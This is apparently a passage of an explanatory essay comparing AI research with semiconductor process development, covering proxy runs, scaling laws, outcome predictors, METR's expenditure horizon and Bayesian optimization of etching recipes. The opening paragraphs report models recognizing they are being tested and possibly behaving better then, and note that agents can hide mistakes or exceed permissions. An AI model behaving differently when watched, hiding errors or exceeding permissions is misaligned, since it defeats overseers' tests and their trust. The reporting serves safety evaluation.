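OpenAI used a related method for GPT-6 Astra. It took 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding work and had another AI system imitate the software tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced this awareness, Astra still received about 57 percent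 fewer serious flags. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though Astra may have behaved better because it recognized tests without saying so.

How long such checks take depends on how rare the problem is. If a model does something harmful in 3 of every 100,000 conversations, a developer needs about 100,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A field trial with 2,000 conversations a day would take 50 days, while a service with a million a day would take less than three hours. Releasing the model is by far the quickest way to collect the evidence, but then users bear the harm, whereas a chipmaker can throw away a bad calibration wafer.

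Developers can limit this risk by starting with a small, closely watched group. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI did this with an internal model built to work alone for long periods, and saw unwanted behavior that its existing tests had missed. Outside reviewers can also check the tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, agreed in November 2026, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception.

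Having more users doesn't speed up every kind of check. A company that wants to know whether AI-written code is still easy to maintain after a year has to wait a year. Finding faults in a benchmark can also be slow. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it. Wafers take weeks or months to get through the factory, so feedback on an AI model can arrive much sooner or much later than feedback on a chip.

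### When the laboratory is the user

Forethought's argument requires only that AI be useful for AI research, which happens inside the laboratory. A company can give a new model to its own researchers and see whether the model's code runs and whether its ideas lower the training loss of the next model. This tests the model on the real task instead of a benchmark, and the company doesn't have to wait for outside customers. The reality gap may therefore be smallest in the work that would drive a feedback loop.

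Safety is harder to check this way. An agent can hide a mistake or exceed its permissions inside a laboratory too, and a falling training loss would not reveal it. Rare failures take many tasks to find, and a clean record is less reassuring when models can recognize tests. If agents ran most of the research cycle, a laboratory could probably improve speed and training loss faster than it could show that the resulting models were safe to use.

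## Can AI researchers replace large experiments with cheaper ones?

Often they can. Researchers can usually pick the better of two sets of training data from runs that use about 2 percent as much compute as the large run, and AI models can sometimes pick the better of two ideas from a written description alone. But both methods are wrong often enough that someone still has to train large models to check the results.

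The closest equivalent to a chip simulator in AI research is a method that estimates the result of a large training run with less compute. Researchers can do a proxy run, in which they train a small model and assume that a large one would behave the same way. They can fit a formula called a scaling law to several small runs and use it to predict a larger one. They can also use a learned predictor, an AI model that forecasts the result from a description of the experiment or from the first part of the run.

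### Choosing training data with small models

A company that trains a language model has to decide which text to include and how strictly to filter it. It commonly trains a small model on each option, then trains the large model on the data that produced the best small model. Until recently it was hard to know how often this method picks the wrong data, because a company that trains only one large model never finds out how the rejected options would have done.

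In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained the rejected options too. They used 25 data "recipes", each a different choice of sources and filters, and trained models of 14 sizes on each one, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). They trained each combination with three random seeds, which determine the starting values and the order of the text, but stopped most of the smaller models' repeat runs early. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, or about 94 years on a single chip.

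They then scored the models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions and compared the recipes in pairs. In about 80 percent of pairs, the recipe that did better with 150 million parameters also did better with 1 billion. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The smaller run therefore used about 2 percent as much compute as the larger one.

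Twenty-five recipes make 300 pairs, so an accuracy of 80 percent means about 60 wrong choices. Some of these may be harmless, because the score counts confusing two nearly equal recipes as heavily as choosing a much worse one. On the other hand, a billion parameters is small for a commercial language model, and the experiment doesn't show how well the ranking at that size would hold for a much larger model.

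The usefulness of a small experiment depends heavily on what researchers measure. A small model fails almost every programming problem, so researchers can learn little about the data from its percentage of correct answers. Magnusson and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model gets the answer right. This raised small models' accuracy in predicting the better data recipe from little better than guessing to about 80 percent for two programming tests, but it didn't help with two mathematics tests.

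### Extrapolating from several sizes

A proxy run at one size can't show whether a method's advantage is growing or shrinking. Researchers can look for such a trend by training models of several sizes and fitting a scaling law:

$$L(C) = E + A \, C^{-b}$$

Here $L$ is the loss that a model reaches with training compute $C$. The irreducible loss $E$ would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The other term is the avoidable part of the loss, which equals $A$ when $C$ is 1. The exponent $b$ determines how quickly this part shrinks as compute grows.

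Suppose researchers train models with method X, using 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and get losses of 3.000, 2.708 and 2.501. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.292. The second lowered it by 0.207, or 71 percent as much. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 71 percent as much as the one before, the loss will fall to 2.355 at 1,000 units and 2.251 at 10,000. These losses correspond to an $E$ of 2, an $A$ of 1 and a $b$ of 0.15. The three small runs used 111 units in total, about 1 percent of the compute needed for the 10,000-unit run.

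Method Y has the same irreducible loss, but an $A$ of 1.3 and a $b$ of 0.2. It starts out worse and improves faster:

| Compute | Loss with method X | Loss with method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.300 |
| 10 | 2.708 | 2.820 |
| 100 | 2.501 | 2.518 |
| 1,000 | 2.355 | 2.327 |
| 10,000 | 2.251 | 2.206 |

The curves cross at about 190 units. A researcher who ranks the methods at 100 units will choose X, while one who extrapolates both curves will choose Y. This is the main argument for using scaling laws instead of a single proxy run.

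Extrapolation also magnifies errors. Suppose an unlucky random seed raises method X's loss at 100 units by 0.01. The fitted curve then predicts a loss of about 2.29 at 10,000 units instead of 2.25, so the error has grown almost fourfold. The estimate of $E$ moves even more, from 2.00 to about 2.10. Since the true difference between the methods at 10,000 units is 0.045, errors of this size can easily determine which one seems better.

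This may be why none of the eight ways of fitting scaling laws that Magnusson and colleagues tried in the DataDecide experiment gave more accurate decisions than ranking the recipes at one size with the same amount of compute. Ranking at one size can't predict whether two recipes' curves will cross. The curves seemed to cross often, although random variation made true crossings hard to identify. The fitted curves probably introduced about as many mistakes as they avoided. A method outside these eight could still do better than ranking.

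### Predicting skills from loss

Even an accurate forecast of the loss may not predict how well a model will do a particular task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed results from an earlier project that had tested models of different sizes on 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly enough to fit a simple curve on only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

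The choice of text for measuring the loss could even reverse the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two collections of training text, on a test of answering questions in a conversation. For a given loss, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to do better on the test when the loss was measured on text from C4, but the models trained on C4 seemed to do better when it was measured on program code. The models and their test scores were the same in both cases.

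Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers set up the tests. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one project but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer choices. On a reading test, one project found no trend because its models had losses that were too similar. With better experiments, more than 39 percent of tasks might be predictable. For now, a laboratory has to check each task it cares about, much as an engineer checks a mask-correction model on patterns that weren't used to fit it.

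### Gains that grow with compute

The crossing curves in the example are invented, but some real methods become more valuable at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. They trained models of up to 29 million parameters and calculated that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute.

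Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves and estimate that the factor was about 77 at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, when the transformer appeared, and 352 at the amounts used in 2023. Most later improvements to the transformer reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size the team tested, and by less than a factor of 10 in total.

A laboratory that had tested the transformer only on tiny models would have correctly chosen it but greatly underestimated the gain. Gundlach and colleagues raise a more serious possibility, that some methods make small models worse and large ones better, but they don't give an example. If such methods exist, researchers who only keep ideas that work on small models will throw them away.

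A simple formula from Cunningham and colleagues shows how small runs can hide a gain completely. They consider an extreme case in which

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

Here, $C$ instead means the model's capability, $A$ the quality of the algorithm and $T$ the training compute. Suppose that one algorithm has a quality of 2 and another a quality of 10. With one unit of compute, both produce a capability of 1, so even the most careful experiment at that scale would not reveal the difference between them. With five units, the first produces 10 and the second 25.

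Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from changes whose benefits grow with compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted formulas to data on existing models, found that changes in scaling exponents contributed very little. It estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of 3,360, and attribute 88 percent of this, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. These were the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more text.

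Their controlled experiments are better suited to separating the effect of a method from the effect of scale. But they extrapolate from tiny models to 2023 training runs, and results like theirs give reason to doubt such extrapolation. If the measured difference in exponents were 25 percent larger or smaller, the totals would change, but the two changes would still account for most of the gain. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Developers expected to have more compute each year, so they may have looked for methods that suited large models. The pattern would then partly reflect what developers looked for, and not only which methods were available to find.

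Results from small experiments can fail at larger scale, as happened with the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their experiments that developers with more compute should spend most of it on making the model larger. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. Developers had meanwhile trained several large models on too little text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules are almost equally efficient within the range Kaplan and colleagues tested, but that following the 2020 rule at the scale of 2023 would have multiplied the necessary compute by 3.7. Similarly, a TCAD simulator with the wrong parameters can match every anneal at 1,000 degrees and still be wrong at 800.

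### Small models need more tuning

Some proxy runs may give disappointing results because researchers chose the hyperparameters badly. These are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. If researchers choose them well for one method and badly for another, the difference in results may reflect the settings rather than the methods.

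Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that many researchers have found scaling laws unreliable for small models because they tuned hyperparameters too little. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model with 268 million. When they used the best of 4 hyperparameter combinations at each size, no law was visible. With the best of 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with the best of 256 it was accurate.

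Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings work well. In these experiments, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best result for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent for models with 134 million. Researchers therefore need to search much more widely with small models, where each run takes little compute. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, a single run with about a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 combinations at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters would take about a third of the compute of that single run.

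Researchers then have to carry the best settings over to the large model, where they can't afford another search. There are two common ways to do this:

- **Build the change into the training method.** Researchers adjust the formulas for the network's starting values and training steps so that the best settings stay roughly the same at every size. For example, the software may automatically take smaller steps in a wider network, so a learning rate that worked for the small model also works for the large one.
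- **Extrapolate the settings.** If the best learning rates for three models, each four times as large as the last, are 0.008, 0.004 and 0.002, researchers can try 0.001 for the next.

The transfer doesn't have to be perfect, because larger models are usually less sensitive to these choices. Lourie and colleagues think this is why many different transfer methods work reasonably well.

The researchers tested their approach on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle: whether a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, should go before or after the main calculation in each block. Modern practice favors placing them before. The researchers reached the same conclusion by training over 1,500 models of up to 134 million parameters each, for about the price of five training runs of a billion-parameter model.

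Even so, the researchers needed more than extrapolation to reach their answer. Their fitted curves predicted that the unfashionable design would win at sizes beyond those they had tested if each design had its own irreducible loss, but never if both had the same one. They settled the question with other evidence, including how hard the unfashionable design was to tune. They also knew the accepted answer in advance, so the case is better evidence that small experiments can recover a known result than of how they would do on an open question.

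The approach applies to changes in the model, with the training data held fixed. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same skills when they have the same loss, so researchers can safely aim for a lower loss. This doesn't hold across different data, which is why Lourie and colleagues don't expect their method to work for choosing data. Small runs worked fairly well for choosing data in the DataDecide experiment, but that experiment scored models on questions rather than on loss.

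### Forecasting a result without training anything

Unlike a proxy run, a learned predictor of research results uses almost no compute, since it only reads a description. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads about two competing ideas and predicts which one did better on a set of tests. The system combines a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 past comparisons from published papers with a tool for finding related work. It was right on 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs, compared with about half for GPT-4.1 without this training.

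The researchers asked about each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and counted a prediction as correct only if both answers were right. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a model guessing at random each time would score only 25 percent. A model that picked a favorite at random and gave the same answer both times would score 50 percent.

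Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing and gave them 45 pairs from their own specialties. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each.

| Who made the prediction | Correct, out of 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Trained system | 29 (64.4%) |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 (60.0%) |
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |

The researchers identified the best experts only after seeing their scores, so a laboratory couldn't have known in advance whom to trust. The system beat the majority vote by a large margin, but that margin is only seven pairs, and it beat the best experts by two. A researcher who has worked on a problem for months might also do better than an expert who spends nine minutes on someone else's problem.

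The system might also have already read the results. To prevent this, every test pair included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the end of GPT-4.1's training data, and the search tool could return only earlier papers. The researchers then tested the system on 33 pairs of ideas that had never appeared online, each of which experts had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out. It was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6 percent. The system could not have read these results, but its score is weak evidence of skill, since coin tosses would do at least as well about 8 percent of the time.

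Later experiments suggest that models can learn this skill but that it transfers poorly to other subjects. Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller open model on comparisons from language-processing leaderboards. It scored 77.1 percent on new pairs from the same field, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5, which had no such training. A version trained to explain its reasoning scored 67.5 percent on a test set from Wen and colleagues. On other subjects, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, none of the trained versions reached 50 percent.

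To decide whether a run is worthwhile, a researcher needs to know the likely size of the difference as well as the likely winner. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading models to predict how much each of 269 ideas would change a program's score. Three of the models had proposed and carried out the ideas specifically for the study, so there were no published results for the predictors to remember. These three showed no sign of favoring their own ideas. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82 percent of ideas, but its predictions shared only about half of their variation with the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.49$). All five models predicted changes that were too small.

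Such predictions can help researchers decide what to run first. Under a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues calculate that the idea Opus 5.5 predicts will do best would, on average, deliver 70 percent of the best idea's gain over an average idea. But accuracy varied widely between tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 for detecting abusive comments and 0.39 for recognizing dog breeds. A laboratory with a new task wouldn't know how accurate the predictions were until it had run some experiments.

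No predictor can be perfect, because the experiments are noisy. *TasteVal* (2026) notes that programmers can implement the same description in slightly different but equally correct ways, and that even identical code can give different results on parallel chips. Some failures also depend on details that a description omits. *MLE-World* (2026) trained a model to read the full program and predict what would happen when it ran. The model used at least 13 times less computing time than large general-purpose models, and did worst at predicting which programs would run out of time.

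Agents can combine prediction with real experiments. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that predicts which of its candidate programs are promising, then runs those to check. It reached its final result six times as fast as agents that relied on running everything, and its results were 6 percent better.

### Stopping a run early

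Researchers can also start an expensive run and stop it early if it goes badly. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could make this judgment. It showed 11 language models the first 20 percent of each of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. The forecasts were scored on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 means perfect.

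For runs with a smooth loss curve, the best language model scored 0.66, while a conventional curve-fitting program, which had no description of the experiment, scored 0.62. For reinforcement learning, where the curves are noisier, the best language model scored 0.43 and the curve-fitting program only 0.13. A description of the experiment seems to help most when the early curve contains little information.

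In a trial on groups of related runs, Zhao and colleagues used a language model's forecasts to choose which run in each group to finish. The chosen runs ended very close to the best result, and the method needed at least a third less training compute than continuing whichever runs were ahead. But no forecaster could reliably predict which runs would fail. Stopping runs early is therefore a more dependable way to save compute on mediocre runs than to prevent failures that use a lot of compute.

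### Large runs as calibration

A large training run checks the predictions of these methods, as a test wafer checks those of TCAD, and researchers use the result to correct the next prediction. They have to repeat the check as AI methods change, because a scaling law for one design may not fit another, and a predictor trained on past papers may be unreliable for a new kind of idea.

The comparison with chip simulation is limited because a small training run is the same kind of thing as a large one. The reality gap between them is a difference in size, which researchers can narrow by training progressively larger models. A chip engineer has no such series of steps between a simulation and a wafer. Learned predictors are closer to TCAD because they predict an experiment's result without running it.

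Calibration can also be cheaper in AI, because a company can sell the large model it trained to test its predictions, whereas engineers usually have no use for a calibration wafer after measuring it. But a company that trains only the model it predicts will be best learns whether that model's loss was as expected, not whether another method would have beaten it. To test its choice, it has to train models with at least two methods, at a size where their ranking could change.

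As with wafers, not every small run replaced a large one, because no laboratory would have trained 25 full-size models to choose its data. Even with cheaper experiments, the cost of research on training language models has grown exponentially, as Lourie and colleagues observe. Laboratories seem to have used proxy runs mainly to try more ideas, as chip engineers used simulation to examine more recipes.

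How much compute a laboratory should use to check a ranking depends on where it expects the ranking to change. In the invented example, training both methods with 1,000 units of compute would show that Y had overtaken X. The two runs together would use a fifth as much compute as one run with 10,000 units. But if Y overtook X only at 5,000 units, the same runs would show X ahead, and the laboratory would stay with the wrong method.

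## Who reaches a technical target more cheaply, people or machines?

Neither people nor machines are cheaper at every stage. At Lam Research, the best engineer reached an etching target for $105,000 in a simulated contest. When an algorithm took over from the engineer partway, the total cost usually fell to about half that. In a test by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, AI agents cost less than people for speeding up a training program by about 1 percent, but people cost less for larger gains. These two studies concern who should choose the experiments, whereas proxy runs lower the cost of each experiment.

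### A contest with simulated wafers

Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research turned etching into a game that both engineers and algorithms could play. The player has to find a recipe of 11 settings that etches a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. The result has to meet six specifications, such as the width of the hole at the top and the height of the protective mask that remains. The player submits a batch of one or more recipes, sees the measurements and a cross-section of each hole, and tries again until a recipe meets every specification.

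Each recipe costs $1,000 for the wafer and microscopy, and each batch costs another $1,000 for running the equipment. Lam Research estimated these charges from its actual costs, but the game used a simulator instead of real wafers.

Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They submitted an average of four recipes at a time. All made quick progress at first but slowed near the target, where they struggled to meet all six specifications at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. One senior engineer reached the target for $105,000, the lowest cost of the six.

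### How Bayesian optimization picks a recipe

The algorithms in the contest used Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings when each test is expensive. It works as follows:

1. Test a few recipes and calculate how far each result is from the target.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts this distance for every untested recipe, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Use the predictions and uncertainties to choose the next recipe.
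4. Test it, add the result to the data, and return to the second step.

The most successful algorithm used a Gaussian process as its statistical model. This kind of model assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so its predictions are confident near tested recipes and uncertain far from them. The algorithm then picks the recipe $x$ with the lowest value of

$$\mu(x) - \kappa \, \sigma(x)$$

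where $\mu$ is the predicted distance from the target, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty, and $\kappa$ sets how much the algorithm favors uncertain recipes. Suppose one recipe has a predicted distance of 5 with an uncertainty of 1, and another has a predicted distance of 7 with an uncertainty of 4. With a $\kappa$ of 1, their scores are 4 and 3, so the algorithm tests the second recipe. It looks worse, but it could turn out much better. With a $\kappa$ of 0.5, the scores are 4.5 and 5, and the algorithm picks the safer recipe.

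Kanarik and colleagues ran three algorithms 100 times each, giving them no knowledge of etching. Each attempt began with 32 random recipes, and the algorithm then chose one recipe at a time. The researchers stopped most attempts that reached $105,000 without success. The Gaussian-process algorithm beat the best engineer in 11 of its 100 attempts, and the other two algorithms did so in 2 of their 200. The researchers let one attempt continue to the end, and it cost $739,000.

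The charges put the algorithms at a disadvantage. Recipes cost $1,250 each when an engineer submitted four at a time, but $2,000 each when an algorithm submitted them one at a time. If the 32 opening recipes counted as one batch, the $739,000 attempt used 385 recipes. At $1,250 each, they would have cost about $481,000, still more than four times what the best engineer spent.

### Handing over partway

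Kanarik and colleagues then gave the algorithms the best engineer's results up to one of five points in that engineer's search, in place of random opening recipes. The engineer also narrowed the range of each setting but had no say after the handover. After the earliest handover, the algorithms beat the engineer in only 20 to 43 percent of attempts. All three algorithms did best with the third handover point. With the Gaussian process, the median total cost was $52,000, including the engineer's share, and Lam Research's *Chips Making Chips* (2023) gives a success rate of 99 percent. Later handovers cost more because the engineer's additional experiments did little to help the algorithm.

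| Who chose the recipes | Cost-to-target | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $105,000 | One attempt, the cheapest of six engineers |
| Algorithm | $739,000 | One attempt, the only one allowed to run past $105,000 |
| Engineer, then algorithm | $52,000 | Median of 100 attempts, at the best handover point |

These three figures often appear together, but they were obtained in different ways. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the unaided programs exceeded $700,000, but that was the cost of a single attempt, using a different algorithm from the one that reached $52,000. The engineer's score is the best of six and may include some luck. All 100 combined attempts started from the same engineer's data, so the 99 percent measures how reliable the algorithm was after one good start, and a different engineer might have given it a worse one.

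Much of the engineer's contribution may have been narrowing the ranges, which raised a random recipe's chance of meeting the target from 0.003 to 0.27 percent, a factor of 90. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that guessing at random within the narrower ranges would beat the engineer about 13 percent of the time, slightly more often than the best algorithm did without help.

The researchers found the best handover point by trying all five, so a company could not know it in advance. In Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik said that a fairly wide range of handover points still saved money.

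### What the simulator left out

Kanarik originally wanted to hold the contest on real wafers. Her co-author Richard Gottscho suggested simulating them, because variation between wafers and machines would have made the results hard to interpret. The simulator also let the researchers repeat the game hundreds of times, which would have been too expensive in a laboratory.

The dollar amounts are therefore scores in a game. The researchers simulated 35,000 random recipes to estimate the odds of succeeding by luck, and by their figures about one met the target. At the 11 cents per simulation that Lam Research quotes, this search cost less than $4,000. A company that already had an accurate simulator of its own reactor could therefore run a random search on it and test the best recipe on a wafer. The game's charge of $1,000 per recipe is realistic only because engineers rarely have a simulator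 they can trust that far for a new process.

The researchers adjusted their simulator until it qualitatively matched earlier experiments. Real equipment is less predictable, and Kanarik says that a recipe from three years ago would probably give a different result today. Combining engineers and algorithms may well have the same advantage in real reactors, but Kanarik and colleagues expect noise and gradual changes in the equipment to affect the best point to hand over from one to the other.

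### An optimizer on a real machine

In 2023, Kanarik said that Lam Research was already using the approach on real processes "with good results", though still at an early stage. She gave no figures, and the company doesn't seem to have published any since.

The best public evidence from a real tool concerns a different step, cutting a finished wafer into chips with a laser. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), from Radboud University and the equipment maker ASMPT, let an optimizer choose 11 laser settings for production wafers. It took about three weeks and four wafers. An engineer usually gets two to four weeks and two or three wafers for this job, so the optimizer didn't save time or wafers, but it reduced the expertise needed because a technician could run the experiments.

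| Who developed the process | Wafers cut per hour |
|---|---|
| Engineer, starting from a standard recipe | 3.01 |
| Optimizer | 3.25 |
| Optimizer, then engineer | 4.03 |

All three processes met the quality requirements, and the chips showed no clear difference in strength when tested. The best result came from having the machine go first and the engineer last, the reverse of Lam Research's order. The optimizer's process was only 8 percent faster than the engineer's own, and the engineer's single round of changes then raised the optimizer's speed by 24 percent.

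But the combined process included three weeks of machine search as well as the engineer's work, and nobody tested an engineer working alone with the same extra effort. The optimizer also had human help from the start. Process experts had decided how to weigh speed against strength and damage, and the researchers had tuned its statistical model on an earlier experiment with plain silicon. The study therefore shows that an engineer can improve on an optimizer's result, but it doesn't show which order is cheaper.

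Leeftink and colleagues also used the fitted model to find a faster process, without running further experiments to refine it. The resulting process cut 3.34 wafers an hour, but the test wafer's cracked-corner rate was 16 percent, above the permitted limit.

### How far an agent's budget goes

METR compared people with language-model agents in July 2026, using a measure it calls the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below it, the agent gives more improvement for the money, and above it the person does. If $G(x)$ is the percentage improvement an agent achieves with $x$ dollars, and people need $c$ dollars for each 1 percent, the horizon is the budget $x^*$ at which

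$$G(x^*) = \frac{x^*}{c}$$

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to compare how cheaply people and machines reach a technical target. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate $c$, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The two had spent 142 hours on improvements totaling 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours behind every record, and raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. This gave about 16 hours per 1 percent, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

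Six models then worked alone for up to five days each, with a budget of up to $10,000 for the model and its experiments. They started from the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and a final improvement of about 1.5 percent. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and an improvement of about 1 percent.

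At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. METR estimates that people had put about 1,650 hours into the speedrun, worth roughly $250,000, so the agents' contribution was small in comparison.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the two best models' ideas, but those ideas produced only 50 to 60 percent of the models' speedup. The maintainer rejected changes that depended too closely on the exact loss target, such as skipping part of the training calculation once the model had nearly reached it. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variations, mostly small changes to settings. It also found a better way to load the training data, which was the change the maintainer liked best.

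The agents needed far more computing than the people did. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs, partly because METR gave each agent constant access to 32 chips. One human contributor spent about $3,000 on computing for 18 records, or less than $170 each. METR left such spending out of the human baseline, but including it would add only about 5 percent to the cost of a record that took 24 hours of work.

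Unpaid thinking could matter much more. The same contributor reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR did not count. Spread over 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, so the human cost of an improvement could be more than twice METR's figure. A higher human cost would make the agents look better, and the horizon is very sensitive to this estimate. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400 if people needed $10,000 for each 1 percent, but only $120 if they needed $1,000.

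METR names several other limitations:

- **Earlier agent work.** The 78th record already included some improvements by AI, which probably left fewer easy gains for the agents.
- **Training on the task.** AI companies may have trained their models on this contest, which would make the agents look better than they are on new problems. METR discarded its runs from an older record because the models remembered later solutions.
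- **Mixed teams.** METR tested agents working alone, whereas researchers usually work with them.
- **The kind of problem.** The measure suits problems with a single score and steady progress. It would be hard to apply to research that depends on rare breakthroughs.

METR also did not test the newest models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and no later results seem to be public. Since the oldest models tested had a horizon of zero, newer ones could well have horizons above $3,300.

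### Agents take the easy gains first

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), who work at METR, offer an explanation for agents' early lead in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents can reach only the low ones but pick those more cheaply. The share of apples left on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1 - \lambda) e^{-r_H x_H}$$

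where $\lambda$ is the share within the agents' reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which each finds the apples it can reach.

Suppose that people find 63 percent of the remaining apples for every $10,000 spent, and that agents can reach only half of the apples but find those five times as fast per dollar. Agents would find 37.5 percent of all the apples with the first $2,770 and only another 9.4 percent with the next $2,770, so a second run would add much less than the first.

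At this point people find as much per additional dollar as agents do, so the company should switch to people. Finding the same 37.5 percent with people alone would have cost $4,700, so using agents has saved $1,930. The saving stays the same however far the company continues, because people make all further progress at the usual cost. The agents' expenditure horizon in this example is about $6,600, more than three times the saving, so the horizon should not be read as a measure of money saved.

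In this model, a better agent gives a one-time jump in progress, and the next jump comes when a new agent can get further. Cunningham and Shetty's real examples fit this pattern loosely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 worked, for a gain of roughly 11 percent, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. The size of a typical jump is uncertain. Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of what agents could add to a well-optimized program in March 2026: the equivalent of about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another.

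### Does prior knowledge explain the order?

Lam Research's cheapest method used people first and the algorithm last. This conflicts less than it seems to with Cunningham and Shetty's recommendation to spend on agents first, which means only that a small budget should go entirely to agents. In the apple-picking formula, the result depends only on how much a company spends on people and on agents, so it could hire them in either order.

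The order of experiments mattered in the etching game because each one helped the player choose the next. Cunningham and Shetty leave this out by assuming that finding one apple makes it no easier to find another. The goals also differed, since a small speedup is useful by itself, but an etching recipe that meets five of the six specifications has not reached the target.

METR's agents also started late, after people had done most of the work behind the first 77 records. The agents mostly adjusted the settings of a well-designed program. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that agents are good at refining an existing solution and worse at finding a very different one. Lam Research's algorithms had the same strength and weakness.

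Prior knowledge could explain some of the remaining difference. A bare optimizer starts with no information about which settings matter, whereas a language model was trained on text about many earlier methods and can skip a lot of bad ones. Neither study tested this hypothesis. The etching game gives it some support, since experience halved the engineers' costs, though it no longer seemed to help during fine-tuning. Kanarik said that senior engineers, junior engineers and novices all appeared to be "shooting in the dark" at that stage.

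Research on optimization also suggests that knowledge matters most at the beginning. *HapBO* (2026) states that an expert's knowledge saves the most experiments when the budget is small and the statistical model has little data. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) notes that strong early gains have been reported for several combinations of language models and Bayesian optimization. *Bayesian Optimization with Rich Auxiliary Information via LLMs* (2026) describes one of them, LLINBO, which often follows the language model's suggestions at first and relies more on the Gaussian process as results come in. This order is the same as Lam Research's, except that a language model takes the engineer's place.

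General knowledge may not be enough for a specialized process. Li and colleagues gave their mask-correction agent process manuals as well as feedback from the software. There is also evidence against relying on language models for this kind of search. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which language models did not respond to experimental results and conventional optimizers consistently did better. A language model that ignores results might still make a good first guess, but it would be little help once the search was near the target.

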